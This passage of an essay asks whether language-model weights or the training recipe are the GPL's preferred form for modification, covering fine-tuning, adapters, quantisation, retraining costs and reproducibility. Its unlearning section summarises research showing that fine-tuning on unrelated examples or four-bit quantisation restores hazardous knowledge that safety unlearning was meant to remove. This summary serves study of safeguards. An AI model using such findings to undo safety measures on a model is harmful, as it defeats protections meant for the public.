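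Projects also have to decide whether to keep generated files in the repository, where they can stop matching the grammar. GCC, the GNU compiler, had removed its generated parsers from its repository by July 2000, and its developers were discussing synchronisation in *Re: PATCH: Remove generated YACC stuff* (2000). Emacs removed most of its generated CEDET parsers from its repository in November 2013. Its build rules after that change run Bovine or Wisent on each grammar, with one exception.

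### Tools that need their own output

The exception is the parser that reads grammar files. Wisent generates this parser from a grammar too, but needs the parser to read any grammar. Engster explained in 2013 that CEDET worked around this by using a simpler fallback parser when the generated one was missing. Emacs instead kept a generated copy in its repository. That copy already differed slightly from its grammar in the lines that load other files.

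Bison has the same circular dependency. It needs a parser to read grammar files, and its developers wrote that parser as a Bison grammar. Turning that grammar into C takes a working copy of Bison, so a person with only the grammar and a C compiler could not build Bison. The repository therefore also holds the generated C file, which carries the Free Software Foundation's copyright notice and is marked as made by Bison 3.7.4.23-44a69. This looks like a version number from between two releases, which would mean that the developers used a Bison they were still working on. With the C file, anyone can compile a first copy of Bison and then use it to regenerate the parser.

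GNU Bison's developers care which copy of Bison generates the parser. When they revised their release procedure, they removed Bison from the list of tools named in announcements, so as not to claim that they had used whatever copy was installed on their machine.

Bison's parser has 123 rules and 167 states, while the adding program's has three rules and eight states, so Bison's developers have good reason to edit the grammar instead of the generated C. The generated C is in the repository because the build cannot start without it, so a file's presence there does not show that it is source.

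### Working rules

These cases suggest looking first at which file the maintainers currently edit to change how the work behaves. A file's language and location are weaker evidence of whether it is the preferred form.

A project can publish generated files if the same package includes the matching version of the source and recipients can get a working generator. It should also make sure that the generated copy doesn't hinder people who edit the source, which PostgreSQL's would have done.

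When people alter the output after generating it, the original input is no longer enough to reproduce what they ship, so they should also publish their changes in a form that others can repeat. This matters most for language models, because post-training usually changes the pretrained weights far more deeply than Chong changed his Lisp files. Publishing only a chat model's pretraining data and code would omit those changes, like restoring the Emacs grammars without the diff of Chong's edits.

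By the same comparison, the weights can be the preferred form. A developer who makes each new version by training the previous weights further, and never returns to the original data, treats those weights much as a Django programmer treats the starter files. One who goes back to the data and retrains from scratch works more like Bison's maintainers.

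## Which changes can be made from the weights, and which need the data and training code?

The GPL defines source code as the preferred form of a work for making modifications, so whether weights count as a model's source depends on which modifications people want and how well each one works from the weights. People who call weights the source usually have fine-tuning in mind, which works well without the original data. Those who disagree tend to mention deleting something from the training data, which nobody can do to a file of weights.

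### Training the weights further

In full fine-tuning, a developer runs the pretraining loop on new examples, such as several thousand customer questions with good answers, and adjusts every weight. The main obstacle is memory, because the usual training method stores about 16 bytes for each weight: the weight itself, the direction in which to shift it, and running averages of earlier shifts. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 128 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip.

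Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this cost by freezing the weights and training a small correction to them. For a weight matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, the new matrix is

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The number *r*, the rank, is small. Suppose *W* is 3 by 3 and *r* is 1, with *B* the column (1, 2, 0) and *A* the row (0, 1, −1). The correction *BA* then has the rows (0, 1, −1), (0, 2, −2) and (0, 0, 0). Six numbers determine all nine entries, but every row has to be a multiple of the same row.

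The saving grows with the size of the matrix. A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, *B* and *A* hold 65,536 numbers each, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many as in the full matrix.

People publish *A* and *B* as a small file called an adapter. Anyone who has the base model can add *BA* to its weights permanently, or keep the adapter separate and swap it for another. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examined 7,051 public LoRA adapters for seven widely used models. The median rank was 16, and three quarters of the adapters changed all seven large matrices in each block. For models with 8 billion weights, the median file was 160 mebibytes, about a hundredth of the size of the model. The formula gives the same figure for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, where rank 16 on seven matrices in each of 32 blocks comes to 41.9 million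 numbers of four bytes each.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. At the usual low ranks, LoRA performed much worse than full fine-tuning, though models trained with it kept more of their other abilities.

Developers who want to add a lot of knowledge can instead use continued pretraining, which resumes next-token prediction on billions of tokens of new text. Fujii and colleagues (2024) used it to make a Japanese model, Swallow, from Meta's Llama 2 without having Meta's training data. They added Japanese characters to the model's vocabulary and trained it on up to 100 billion tokens, and its scores on Japanese tasks were still rising when training ended.

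The original data can still help, because training on new text tends to erode what a model learned from the old text. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) found that continued pretraining could match retraining from scratch on the old and new data combined. They raised the learning rate again at the start, lowered it gradually, and mixed some of the old data into the new. Someone who has only the weights must find a substitute for the old data. General web text is easy to get and probably provides most of the same benefit, but nobody outside the developer can tell how closely it matches the original data.

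### Changes that involve no training

Merging combines several fine-tunes of the same base model. In a simple version, the developer subtracts the base weights *W* from each fine-tune, then adds the scaled differences back to the base:

*W*′ = *W* + λ[(*W*₁ − *W*) + (*W*₂ − *W*)]

If somebody trained *W*₁ on mathematics and *W*₂ on Japanese, *W*′ might be good at both. It might not be, because the two fine-tunes may have moved the same weight in opposite directions. But the arithmetic takes little compute and no training data, and public fine-tunes are easy to find. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) used 12 of them for each base model. Those for Llama-3.1-8B included a Japanese model, an Italian one and one for finance.

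Quantisation stores each weight less precisely. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.337 becomes 0.3. Going from 16 bits per weight to four shrinks a model with 8 billion weights from about 16 gigabytes to about four, small enough for many laptops, but the model loses some accuracy. Quantising is more like compiling a program for a particular machine than editing it, because the user wants the same behaviour in less space. It is also irreversible, since nobody can recover 0.337 from 0.3. Even if weights can be source, some copies are therefore better candidates than others, and a developer who trained at 16 bits but released only a four-bit copy would be withholding the form that most people would prefer for further training.

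Researchers can also edit a single stored fact. Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treated one matrix in the middle of the network as a lookup table. When the model reads "Space Needle", this matrix receives a vector *k* and outputs *Wk*, which steers the model towards Seattle. The researchers computed a vector *v* that would steer it to another city, and then changed the matrix to

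*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*u*ᵀ

where *u* is a vector for which *u*ᵀ*k* = 1. Multiplying *W*′ by *k* now gives *v*. The correction has the same form as a LoRA adapter of rank 1, except that the researchers calculated most of it directly. They chose *u* to disturb other inputs as little as possible. This required a sample of typical inputs, for which they used Wikipedia.

Such edits are narrow. *MQuAKE* (Zhong et al., 2023) found that edited models could repeat a new fact but mostly failed questions whose answers depended on it. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Rome might still answer that visitors need dollars rather than euros.

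### Removing the influence of chosen data

Suppose a publisher wants a novel removed from a model. A developer with the recipe can delete the novel from the data and rerun every training stage from the first one that used it. The new model will not have been trained on the file, although it may still have learned the plot from reviews. Developers can use the same method to filter out dangerous material before training.

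Someone with only the weights can try unlearning, which is further training intended to make the model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. A basic method raises the loss on the unwanted text, which normal training would lower, while also training on ordinary text to preserve the rest of what the model learned. The model soon stops reproducing the unwanted text, but the information may still be in the weights.

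In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning removes facts from the weights or only hides them. After applying unlearning to a set of facts, they fine-tuned the model on some of them and tested it on the rest. They chose facts that nobody could guess from each other, so fine-tuning could not have brought back the remaining facts if unlearning had removed them. But for facts from pretraining, it restored 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning.

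Further training can restore abilities that were removed from a model, even when the training data is unrelated to them. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki et al., 2024) studied models after RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous topics. Fine-tuning on 10 unrelated examples recovered most of the hazardous abilities.

In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recovered unlearned knowledge without any training. Models unlearned with methods that also try to preserve general abilities retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost, and 83% after the researchers quantised them to four bits. They attribute this to such methods changing each weight only slightly. If unlearning shifts a weight from 0.337 to 0.331, rounding turns both values into 0.3 and undoes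 the change.

Suppression is enough for some purposes. A shop that wants its assistant to stop recommending competitors can fine-tune it to do so, and has little reason to worry that somebody will retrain the assistant to undo this. But suppression is not enough when a court, a privacy law or a safety policy requires the information to be removed. The methods in these experiments did not reliably remove it, but retraining without the data does, if the developer can find all the relevant documents.

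### Changing the mixture, or restarting partway

Gary Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, lists other changes that need the training data, not just the weights. A developer might suspect that a model would be safer if it had not been trained on Reddit, or might want a legal model that learned from statutes but not from common law. Further training on statutes would make the model better at statutes without undoing the effects of training on common law.

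His third example is running a large company's training process on one's own text. This needs the company's code and settings but not its data, so a developer that cannot publish its data could still make this change possible.

Some changes require weights from partway through training. EleutherAI published 154 snapshots of each model in its Pythia family, along with the training data in the order the models saw it. In *Pythia*, Biderman and colleagues (2023) used these to study gender bias. They took snapshots from 93% of the way through a run of 300 billion tokens, changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones in the remaining 21 billion tokens, and finished the training. This required the snapshots, the remaining data and the training code. They could not have run the experiment from the final weights alone. Without the snapshots, they would have had to train from the start, on about 14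 times as many tokens.

Redoing only the post-training is easier. Many developers publish the base weights as well as the finished assistant, so someone who dislikes how the assistant behaves can post-train the base weights differently. If a developer publishes only the assistant, users have to start from it and try to train out the behavior they dislike.

### Tokenizers, context length and architecture

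According to a rationale on Debian's website, people cannot properly change a model's tokenizer, context window, position encoding or architecture with the weights alone. *What does "preferred form" really mean in Open Source?*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, adds that nobody can reduce a model's vocabulary without the data.

A developer can change a model's vocabulary starting from the weights. Each token has its own row of numbers in the model, so a developer who doesn't need certain languages can delete the rows for those languages' tokens and leave the rest unchanged. Ushio and colleagues (2023) found that multilingual models generally kept their performance in a given language with about half of the vocabulary. Adding tokens takes more work because the new rows need training, but the Swallow project did it for Japanese. Replacing the whole tokenizer is harder still,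 since the rest of the network was trained on text split the old way.

Developers can also lengthen the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Meta's first Llama model could handle 2,048 tokens. Chen and colleagues (2023) extended this to 32,768 in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation*. They divided every position number by 16, so that even the longest new texts stayed within the range of positions used in the original training, and then trained the model for at most 1,000 more steps.

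The architecture is less fixed than Debian's text suggests, though changing it takes more compute. In *GQA*, Ainslie and colleagues (2023) converted finished models to a faster form of attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another. They averaged some of the matrices together, then continued training on the original pretraining dataset, which was public, using 5% of the pretraining compute. Someone who had the weights but not the data could copy the averaging but would have to find other text for the training. For a bigger redesign, such as doubling the network's width, developers usually train a new model.

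### What people who download models do

Hugging Face lets people label an uploaded model as a fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantised copy of another model. *hf derivatives monthly*, an undated table on the site, counts these derivatives for the 20 organisations whose models have the most. Its total for Qwen, Alibaba's model family, falls between other counts from March and August 2026.

| Base models from | Adapters | Fine-tunes | Quantised copies | All derivatives |
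|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 94,320 | 28,908 | 9,564 | 134,553 |
| Google | 38,865 | 32,433 | 3,187 | 74,703 |
| Meta | 13,225 | 21,056 | 3,597 | 38,818 |
| DeepSeek | 2,100 | 3,131 | 1,748 | 7,439 |
| EleutherAI | 1,529 | 1,333 | 520 | 3,386 |
| All 20 organisations | 225,716 | 166,570 | 25,655 | 423,899 |

Adapters make up 53% of the total, fine-tunes 39% and quantised copies 6%. The table records no merges for any organisation, probably because it does not capture them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) did find merges among 1.86 million models, but they were much rarer than the other types.

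The split between adapters and fine-tunes is less certain than the table suggests, because someone who adds a trained adapter to the base weights may well label the result a fine-tune. The proportions also vary from model to model. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) reports that on 7 January 2026 the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base had 234 fine-tunes, 26 quantised copies, 10 adapters and two merges. This may be because full fine-tuning is affordable at that size.

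Counts of Qwen derivatives vary by source and definition. Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 113,000 in March, or more than 200,000 counting every model tagged Qwen. Its August report, which Constellation Research quotes, gave a total of 151,448, growing by roughly 180 to 210 a day. Alibaba's own figure that month was over 300,000, according to Rai (2026) in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. Many derivatives also go unlabelled. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 29.6% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face named a base model.

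A count of uploads treats an abandoned experiment the same as a popular model. In Kliukovkin's census, 1% of the adapters received 30% of the downloads, and ten people or organisations had uploaded 32% of the adapters. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) weighted models by downloads, using 2,875 popular models that accounted for about half of all downloads on the site. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for 21% of downloads, continued pretraining for 16% and quantisation for 4%. Continued pretraining therefore matters more than its absence from Hugging Face's labels suggests.

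People also build on each other's derivatives. Laufer and colleagues traced 146 descendants of one IBM model over five generations, and found some family trees nearly 40 generations deep. Fine-tunes were far more likely than adapters or quantised copies to have descendants. Programmers build on each other's changes to source code in the same way, so this is the best evidence in these counts that weights can be a preferred form.

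### What the original developers do

Original developers have both the weights and the whole recipe, so their choices are better evidence of which form is preferred for making changes. They work from the weights for some changes and the recipe for others, depending on the size of the change.

Developers usually train a new generation of models from data rather than from the previous generation's weights. Alibaba reported in 2025 that it had pretrained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, roughly twice as many as it used for Qwen2.5. It used the older models to extract text from documents and write synthetic training examples.

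Developers often make a new model by further training the weights of an earlier one. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens and published it in December 2024. It made R1, a reasoning model, by post-training the V3 base weights. For V3.1, it continued pretraining the same base on about 840 billion tokens, mainly to improve its handling of long texts. For V3.2-Exp, in September 2025, it replaced the attention mechanism of a V3.1 model and trained it on about 940 billion more tokens, or 6% of the number used to pretrain V3. DeepSeek could have trained a new model from scratch, but it used existing weights even when changing the architecture.

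However, DeepSeek did this work with its own data, which outsiders did not have even though they had the V3.1 weights. It reported that it adapted V3.2-Exp to the new attention mechanism using text with the same make-up as the text it had used to extend V3.1's context.

Developers also work on the data while they are building a model. According to the discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, they try different ways of filtering and removing duplicates, train a model on each version, and compare the results. Its author concludes that no definition of the preferred form can leave out something that model builders prefer to modify. This argument is good for developers making a new base model, but weaker for a developer preparing the next small update, who may not touch the pretraining data.

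### The argument from common practice

Most of the people who made the hundreds of thousands of fine-tunes and adapters had no alternative to working from the weights, so the number of these derivatives doesn't show that weights are the preferred form. Longpre and colleagues found that models with publicly available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in the period up to 2022 to 39.8% in 2025. Even these figures overstate how often people could have retrained a model from scratch, because the researchers considered only the data used to derive a derivative, not the data used to train its base model. A fine-tune with public examples counted as having available data even if nobody outside the original company had seen the base model's data.

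The dispute over VCG was about the same point. Licquia argued that the original is the source whether or not people have it. If that is right, what people do with a model released without its data does not show which form they would prefer.

The counts also leave out anyone who did choose the data, because Hugging Face defines a derivative as a model that started from another model's weights. Someone who removed part of a published dataset and trained a new model on the rest would have made a new base model. TinyLlama, for example, is a small model that uses Llama 2's architecture and tokenizer but was trained from scratch on public data. *hf derivatives monthly* lists it as a base with 3,315 derivatives of its own. The proportion of derivatives that came from retraining would therefore be zero, however many people worked this way.

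Retraining a large model costs far more than most people can afford, so they might fine-tune even if they had all the data. It seems reasonable to count this as a preference, since programmers prefer editing a grammar to editing the parser Bison generates from it partly because running Bison takes little time or computing power. But cost alone cannot turn an output into source. If a program took a month and a great deal of money to compile, its developers would still edit the source code and pay for the compilation, because patching the binary would be worse. Language model developers, however, often do edit the weights that training produces, and get good results.

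Polls have not settled this question. A participant in the forum discussion ran a poll asking which form a practitioner would use to modify a model, and 87% chose the data over the weights. But only 15 people answered, and they had to choose one or the other.

EleutherAI's models are better evidence because the group released its main language models with their data and code, which gave people a choice. People still made 1,333 fine-tunes and 1,529 adapters from the group's models, so withheld data cannot be the only reason people fine-tune. EleutherAI also trained a second copy of each Pythia model on deduplicated data, which nobody could have done from the weights.

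The weights therefore look like the preferred form for most changes people make, including many that developers with the full recipe make. The data and code are preferable for removing material, changing the data mixture and building a new generation of models. For deep changes to an existing model, such as a new attention mechanism, DeepSeek and *GQA* used the old weights together with data from the original developer's recipe, which someone with only an open-weight model does not have.

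## Can the weights be regenerated from the recipe?

Anyone who wants to remove material from a model or change its data mixture has to train it again. Bison users can regenerate the same parser in moments, which is why GPLv3 can let distributors leave the generated file out. Training costs far more, rarely gives exactly the same result twice, and often depends on things the published recipe doesn't contain.

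### What a rerun costs

Developers estimate the amount of arithmetic in a training run with the formula

*C* = 6*ND*

where *C* is the number of operations (additions and multiplications), *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from what the training code does with each weight for each token. To make a prediction, it multiplies the weight by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. It then works backwards through the network, using two more operations to find how the weight should change and another two to pass the error back to the previous layer.

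For a model with 32 billion weights and 6 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (6 × 10¹²), or about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ in a well-run training job. At that speed the run takes 2.9 billion seconds, or 800,000 GPU-hours, which is 91 years on a single H100 or about 33 days on a thousand of them.

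Olmo 3, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is close enough in size to check the estimate. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining the 32-billion-weight version on 5.5 trillion tokens, for which the formula predicts about 730,000 GPU-hours. The run took 9.5 days on 512 H100s and another 35 days on 1,024, or about 977,000 GPU-hours. Crashes and restarts account for some of the difference, and the formula also omits part of the computation that relates tokens to one another. Including the later training stages, the project took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, which the team priced at $2.75 million, at $2 per GPU-hour. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) gives that price for Olmo 3.1, but Olmo 3.1 Think needed another 21 days on 224 GPUs.

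Someone who has the final settings could repeat the run with slightly fewer GPU-hours, because the nine days of post-training included trial runs to choose those settings, such as four learning rates tried side by side. But pretraining used most of the GPU-hours, and it can't be skipped.

Small models are much cheaper to train. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 2 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens for about $6,900, using consumer graphics cards. It estimates that $4,400 would be enough to match the average score of Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B on 15 benchmarks. The model was trained with the researchers' own recipe, so this shows that a laboratory with little money can make a model about as good as Qwen2-1.5B, not that it can remake Qwen2-1.5B. Repeating someone else's recipe costs whatever that recipe's choices require. The paper puts the cost of reproducing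 SmolLM3-3B, whose recipe is public, at $719,000, about a hundred times the cost of its own model.

### Leela Zero

Debian's contributors argued about this problem in 2018, after one of them packaged Leela Zero, a program that plays Go. DeepMind had published a paper about its Go program, AlphaGo Zero, but had not released the weights. Leela Zero's developers reimplemented the program from the paper and released their code under the GPL. They estimated that recomputing AlphaGo Zero's weights would take about 1,700 years on commodity hardware, so they asked volunteers to share the work.

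Lumin (2018), in *Concerns to software freedom when packaging deep-learning based appications*, argued that even a network released under the GPL would not be entirely free, because training relied on Nvidia's proprietary software. Without that software, a job that took a day could take months. Lumin accepted that this broke no clause of the GPL. Smedegaard (2018) replied that if training without it was possible but 100 times slower, people could still reproduce the network.

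Ximin Luo (2018), who had packaged the program, thought the source was clearly the raw game data and the training code, all of it openly licensed. The data came to 600 gigabytes by Luo's corrected figure. Individuals and small non-profit organisations could not easily run the training, so Debian's package contains no weights. Debian's notes for users include instructions for downloading the best network and a warning that generating it takes software from outside the main archive. Debian still carries the program, and the Debian Package Tracker lists a new revision in October 2026.

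sfeam (2018), a reader of the news site LWN, asked in *Deep learning and free software* whether the GNU Scientific Library was unfree too, since it contains tables of coefficients that would be tedious to recompute. This is a fair answer to the complaint about cost. But anyone who recomputes a coefficient gets the same number and can check the table one entry at a time, whereas retraining a network does not reliably reproduce its weights. Another reader, wx (2018), passed on reports from colleagues in *Let's not exaggerate* that networks trained with Google's TensorFlow software often differed wildly between runs, even for people who had all the code and data.

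### Why two runs differ

Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1.004 and rounds it to 1.00 both times, so the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds to 1.01.

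A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of units that work in parallel, and different GPU models split it differently. Some fast code adds partial sums in whatever order they arrive, so even the same machine can produce different results for the same sum. The differences are tiny at first, but each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so they can grow over the tens of thousands of steps in a run.

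The other main cause is the random seed, a number that starts a random number generator. Training code uses random numbers to choose the starting weights and to shuffle the data. Publishing the seed helps, but Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues point out in *OPEN-1B* (2026) that the random numbers a seed gives depend on the hardware, and that they differ between ordinary processors, Nvidia's GPUs and Apple's. The order of the data can also depend on how many GPUs share the work. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, the weights also depend on compiler versions, drivers and the connections between GPUs.

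### Bit-exact training

Developers can remove these differences if they plan for it. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens. Anyone can repeat any step of the run on different hardware, including a laptop, and get exactly the same bits. The team fixed the order of additions in every sum and used a generator that computes each random number from the seed and a position, so the numbers are the same on any machine. It also put the data into a single sequence that stays the same however many GPUs read it.

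The fixed arithmetic made training about five times slower than ordinary code on the same 48 H100s. The run used about 32,000 GPU-hours, so one H100 would need more than three and a half years to repeat it. The team considers replaying the whole run on one machine infeasible and instead asks many people to check a few steps each. Gensyn describes the library behind the fixed arithmetic as proprietary, whereas Bison is free software.

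Two papers from November 2026 take the approach further. *CertiSum* (2026) covers bit-identical training with four-bit numbers on different hardware platforms, and *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) covers reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training. Using matching equipment can also help. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that finished models gave identical results on different cards of the same type, provided the software and the way of dividing the work also matched. That result applies to running a model, though, and training involves many more steps and usually many more machines.

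Regenerating the same weights depends on what the original developer did. If the developer let the hardware add numbers in any order during training and didn't record the order, nobody can work it out afterwards, and a rerun will almost certainly produce different weights.

### How far apart the results are

Two models with different weights can behave the same way. The two-weight adding model has only one good solution, so every long enough run ends near 1 and 1, but a large network has a great many. Swapping two units in the middle of a network, along with all their connections, would move many of the weights without changing any output. Comparing what two models do is therefore more informative than comparing them weight by weight.

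The best evidence comes from EleutherAI's Pythia models, whose data, code and settings are public. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) reran the training 45 times, using nine new seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Models of the same size generally had similar accuracy, but they often chose different answers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On a test with four equally common answers, two models with that kappa would choose the same answer 62.5% of the time. Two of the nine new runs at the largest size had sudden jumps in loss and ended with scores well outside the usual range, so someone who reran the recipe only once could have got a model like these.

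Results for somewhat larger models vary with the test. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three versions of a model with 3 billion weights averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, but their scores on a grammar test spanned 1.6 points. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences between models with 1.3 billion weights, even when the data came in the same order and only the starting weights changed. Post-training can add variation. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), the standard deviation of accuracy after fine-tuning, across five seeds, was over four points on one task and about a quarter of a point on another.

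*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of Pythia models. The larger models grew more alike late in training, while the smallest did not. The models differed most on rare tokens and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. A rebuilt model may therefore write equally good sentences but differ from the original on obscure facts.

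*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) puts such differences on a common scale. Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to encode one model's text using another model's probabilities, so identical models score 0.

| Models compared | Typical divergence (bits per byte of text) |
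|---|---|
| Same recipe, different seeds | 0.1 |
| A model and its fine-tune | 0.40 |
| A model and its 8-bit copy | 0.44 |
| A model and its 4-bit copy | 0.49 |
| Two models of the same type | 0.95 |
| Any two models | 2.2 |

The figure for seeds comes only from the 410-million-weight Pythia and excludes the two unusual runs, while the other figures come from a mix of popular models. The comparison is still useful because people routinely treat a quantised copy as the same model, and by this measure a rerun with a new seed can be closer to the original than a quantised copy is.

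### Testing for equivalence

These measurements suggest a way to test whether a recipe produces a given model. Someone with the recipe could train several models with different seeds, then measure how far they are from one another and from the released model. If the reruns differ from one another by about 0.1 bits per byte but the released model differs from all of them by 0.4, the seed is unlikely to explain the gap, and the recipe is probably incomplete.

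Kishino and colleagues' method suits this test because it needs only the probabilities that each model gives to a fixed set of texts (they used 10,000). A sensible test would also compare answers to individual questions, as van der Wal and colleagues did, and look separately at rare words. Requiring that nobody be able to tell the two models apart would be too strict, because research mentioned in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) shows that language models can keep fingerprints of their training seed.

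The test is expensive. Five reruns of Olmo 3 would cost nearly $14 million at the team's own rate, so most people would have to try the recipe on smaller models and hope that the result carried over. The test will also miss behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances, because it uses a sample of ordinary text. Leela Zero's volunteers compared networks by having them play each other, which Ximin Luo called "half-done" verification because a network could win its games and still contain secret special cases.

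### What a recipe can leave out

A recipient can run these tests only if they have all the inputs. A grammar is a single file, but a training recipe has many parts, some of which are easy to lose.

Web text is the most obvious example. If a developer publishes a list of web addresses instead of the text, a recipient has to download the pages again. By then some will have disappeared or changed, so even an accurate list may not be enough to rebuild the dataset. Donaghy and colleagues avoided this problem by publishing their entire pretraining dataset.

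The human ratings used in post-training are harder to replace. The conference version of *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies usually keep the feedback they collect from users. A recipient could hire new raters and give them the same instructions, but different people looking at different answers would produce different ratings.

Some training examples come from another company's model. The recipient can reuse these if the developer publishes them. If the recipe gives only the questions and the name of the teacher model, somebody has to run the questions through that model again, and the company may have changed or withdrawn it by then. The company's terms of service may also forbid this use. Tan and colleagues point out that OpenAI prohibits using its models' outputs to develop competing models. Training examples can also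 come from earlier versions of the same model. Leela Zero's volunteers produced its training games this way, so anyone who started again without the saved games would get different games and therefore a different network.

Developers may also depart from their plans during training. The Olmo 3 team planned to lower the learning rate gradually over 5.93 trillion tokens, but ended this stage at 5.5 trillion. It then ran the next stage twice in parallel and merged the two results. Open-1B's run stopped and restarted several times, and the training code skipped ten of the 80,957 steps after two batches of data produced unusually large corrections. Both teams reported these events. If they had published only their original plans, anyone following those plans would have trained the model slightly differently, much as rerunning the generators on the Emacs grammars left out the hand edits.

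Engineering details can matter too. Donaghy and colleagues trained Open-1B mostly with eight-bit arithmetic, then trained the same architecture on the same data in the same order with ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. After 400 billion tokens, the two models' average losses differed by about 0.2, which means the probabilities they typically gave the right token differed by nearly a fifth. A recipe that omits the number format could therefore produce a noticeably different model.

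### Attempts to rebuild a model

Van der Wal and colleagues came closest to rebuilding a language model from its published recipe, using Pythia's own code, data and settings. But three of them had worked on the original Pythia, so they didn't have to rely on the published recipe alone. They also deliberately chose new seeds. No independent team seems to have repeated a run as large as Olmo 3's and compared the result with the released weights.

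*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* describes an experiment with a stricter aim, in which researchers exactly reproduced six open-source deep-learning models and one commercial one. They recorded the random choices in a training run, replayed them, and removed other sources of variation from the software. This is good evidence that exact rebuilding is possible, but the method depended on having records from the first run.

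Most other attempts began from a paper about a closed model and had to find new data. Tan and colleagues give the example of BLOOM, which the BigScience project trained on a French public supercomputer to replicate models like GPT. The non-profit LAION likewise assembled its own data for OpenCLIP, an open version of OpenAI's CLIP, which matches images with text. Tan and colleagues say such community projects matched or beat similar closed models when they came out.

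Leela Zero was also a rebuild of this sort. Its developers followed the AlphaGo Zero paper fairly closely but corrected a small flaw that had made the edge of the board easier for the network to detect when playing Black than when playing White. They could not compare their network directly with the original because DeepMind had not released it.

These projects produced useful models, but they didn't regenerate the old ones. Debian's rationale likewise counts a model as reproduced if its behaviour is identical or very similar to the original's, but calls a model made from alternative data and new training code a mimic. This distinction seems right for the GPL too, since writing another grammar for the same language doesn't give anyone the source of the first parser.

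### Can a release leave out the weights?

Suppose Alice publishes a model and its complete recipe under the GPL, and Bob fine-tunes the model and publishes the result. Assume for now that weights are object code. To rebuild Bob's model, a recipient needs his data, his code, and Alice's weights, which were the starting point for his training. Can Bob leave out Alice's weights on the grounds that anyone can regenerate them from her recipe?

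He could do this with a generated parser, but he usually can't with a model. If the recipient reran Alice's recipe on different hardware, they would get different weights, and Bob's changes would no longer fit. A LoRA adapter, for instance, contains corrections to particular positions in particular matrices. The weights at those positions would have different functions in the new model, even if it answered questions just as well as the old one. People who build on a model therefore need its exact weights, although a model with equivalent behaviour is enough for someone who only wants to use it.

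Bit-exact training removes this objection and leaves only the cost. The clause sets no limit on time or money, so a literal reader could agree with Smedegaard and count even a slow rerun. But for Open-1B, this would let Bob avoid sending a file of about three gigabytes, while each recipient who wanted it would have to spend about $64,000 at the price the Olmo team used. The exemption makes sense for files that recipients can easily make for themselves, and its drafters are unlikely to have had a case like this in mind.

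None of this makes weights source code, since a compiled program that nobody could rebuild would still be object code. But a Bison grammar makes the C generated from it redundant, because anyone who loses `add.tab.c` can run Bison again. By contrast, if every copy of a model's weights disappeared, rerunning its recipe would usually produce a similar model, at great expense, and adapters made for the old one would be useless.

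## What can outsiders check with the weights alone, and what with the recipe?

The GPL defines source code as the preferred form for modifying a program, but people also want source so they can study a program before trusting it. Weights suit most modifications, though nobody can read them. Even with the training data and code, outsiders might not be able to check a model. A 2024 attack on a widely used piece of free software gives some idea of how much published source helps.

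### The xz backdoor

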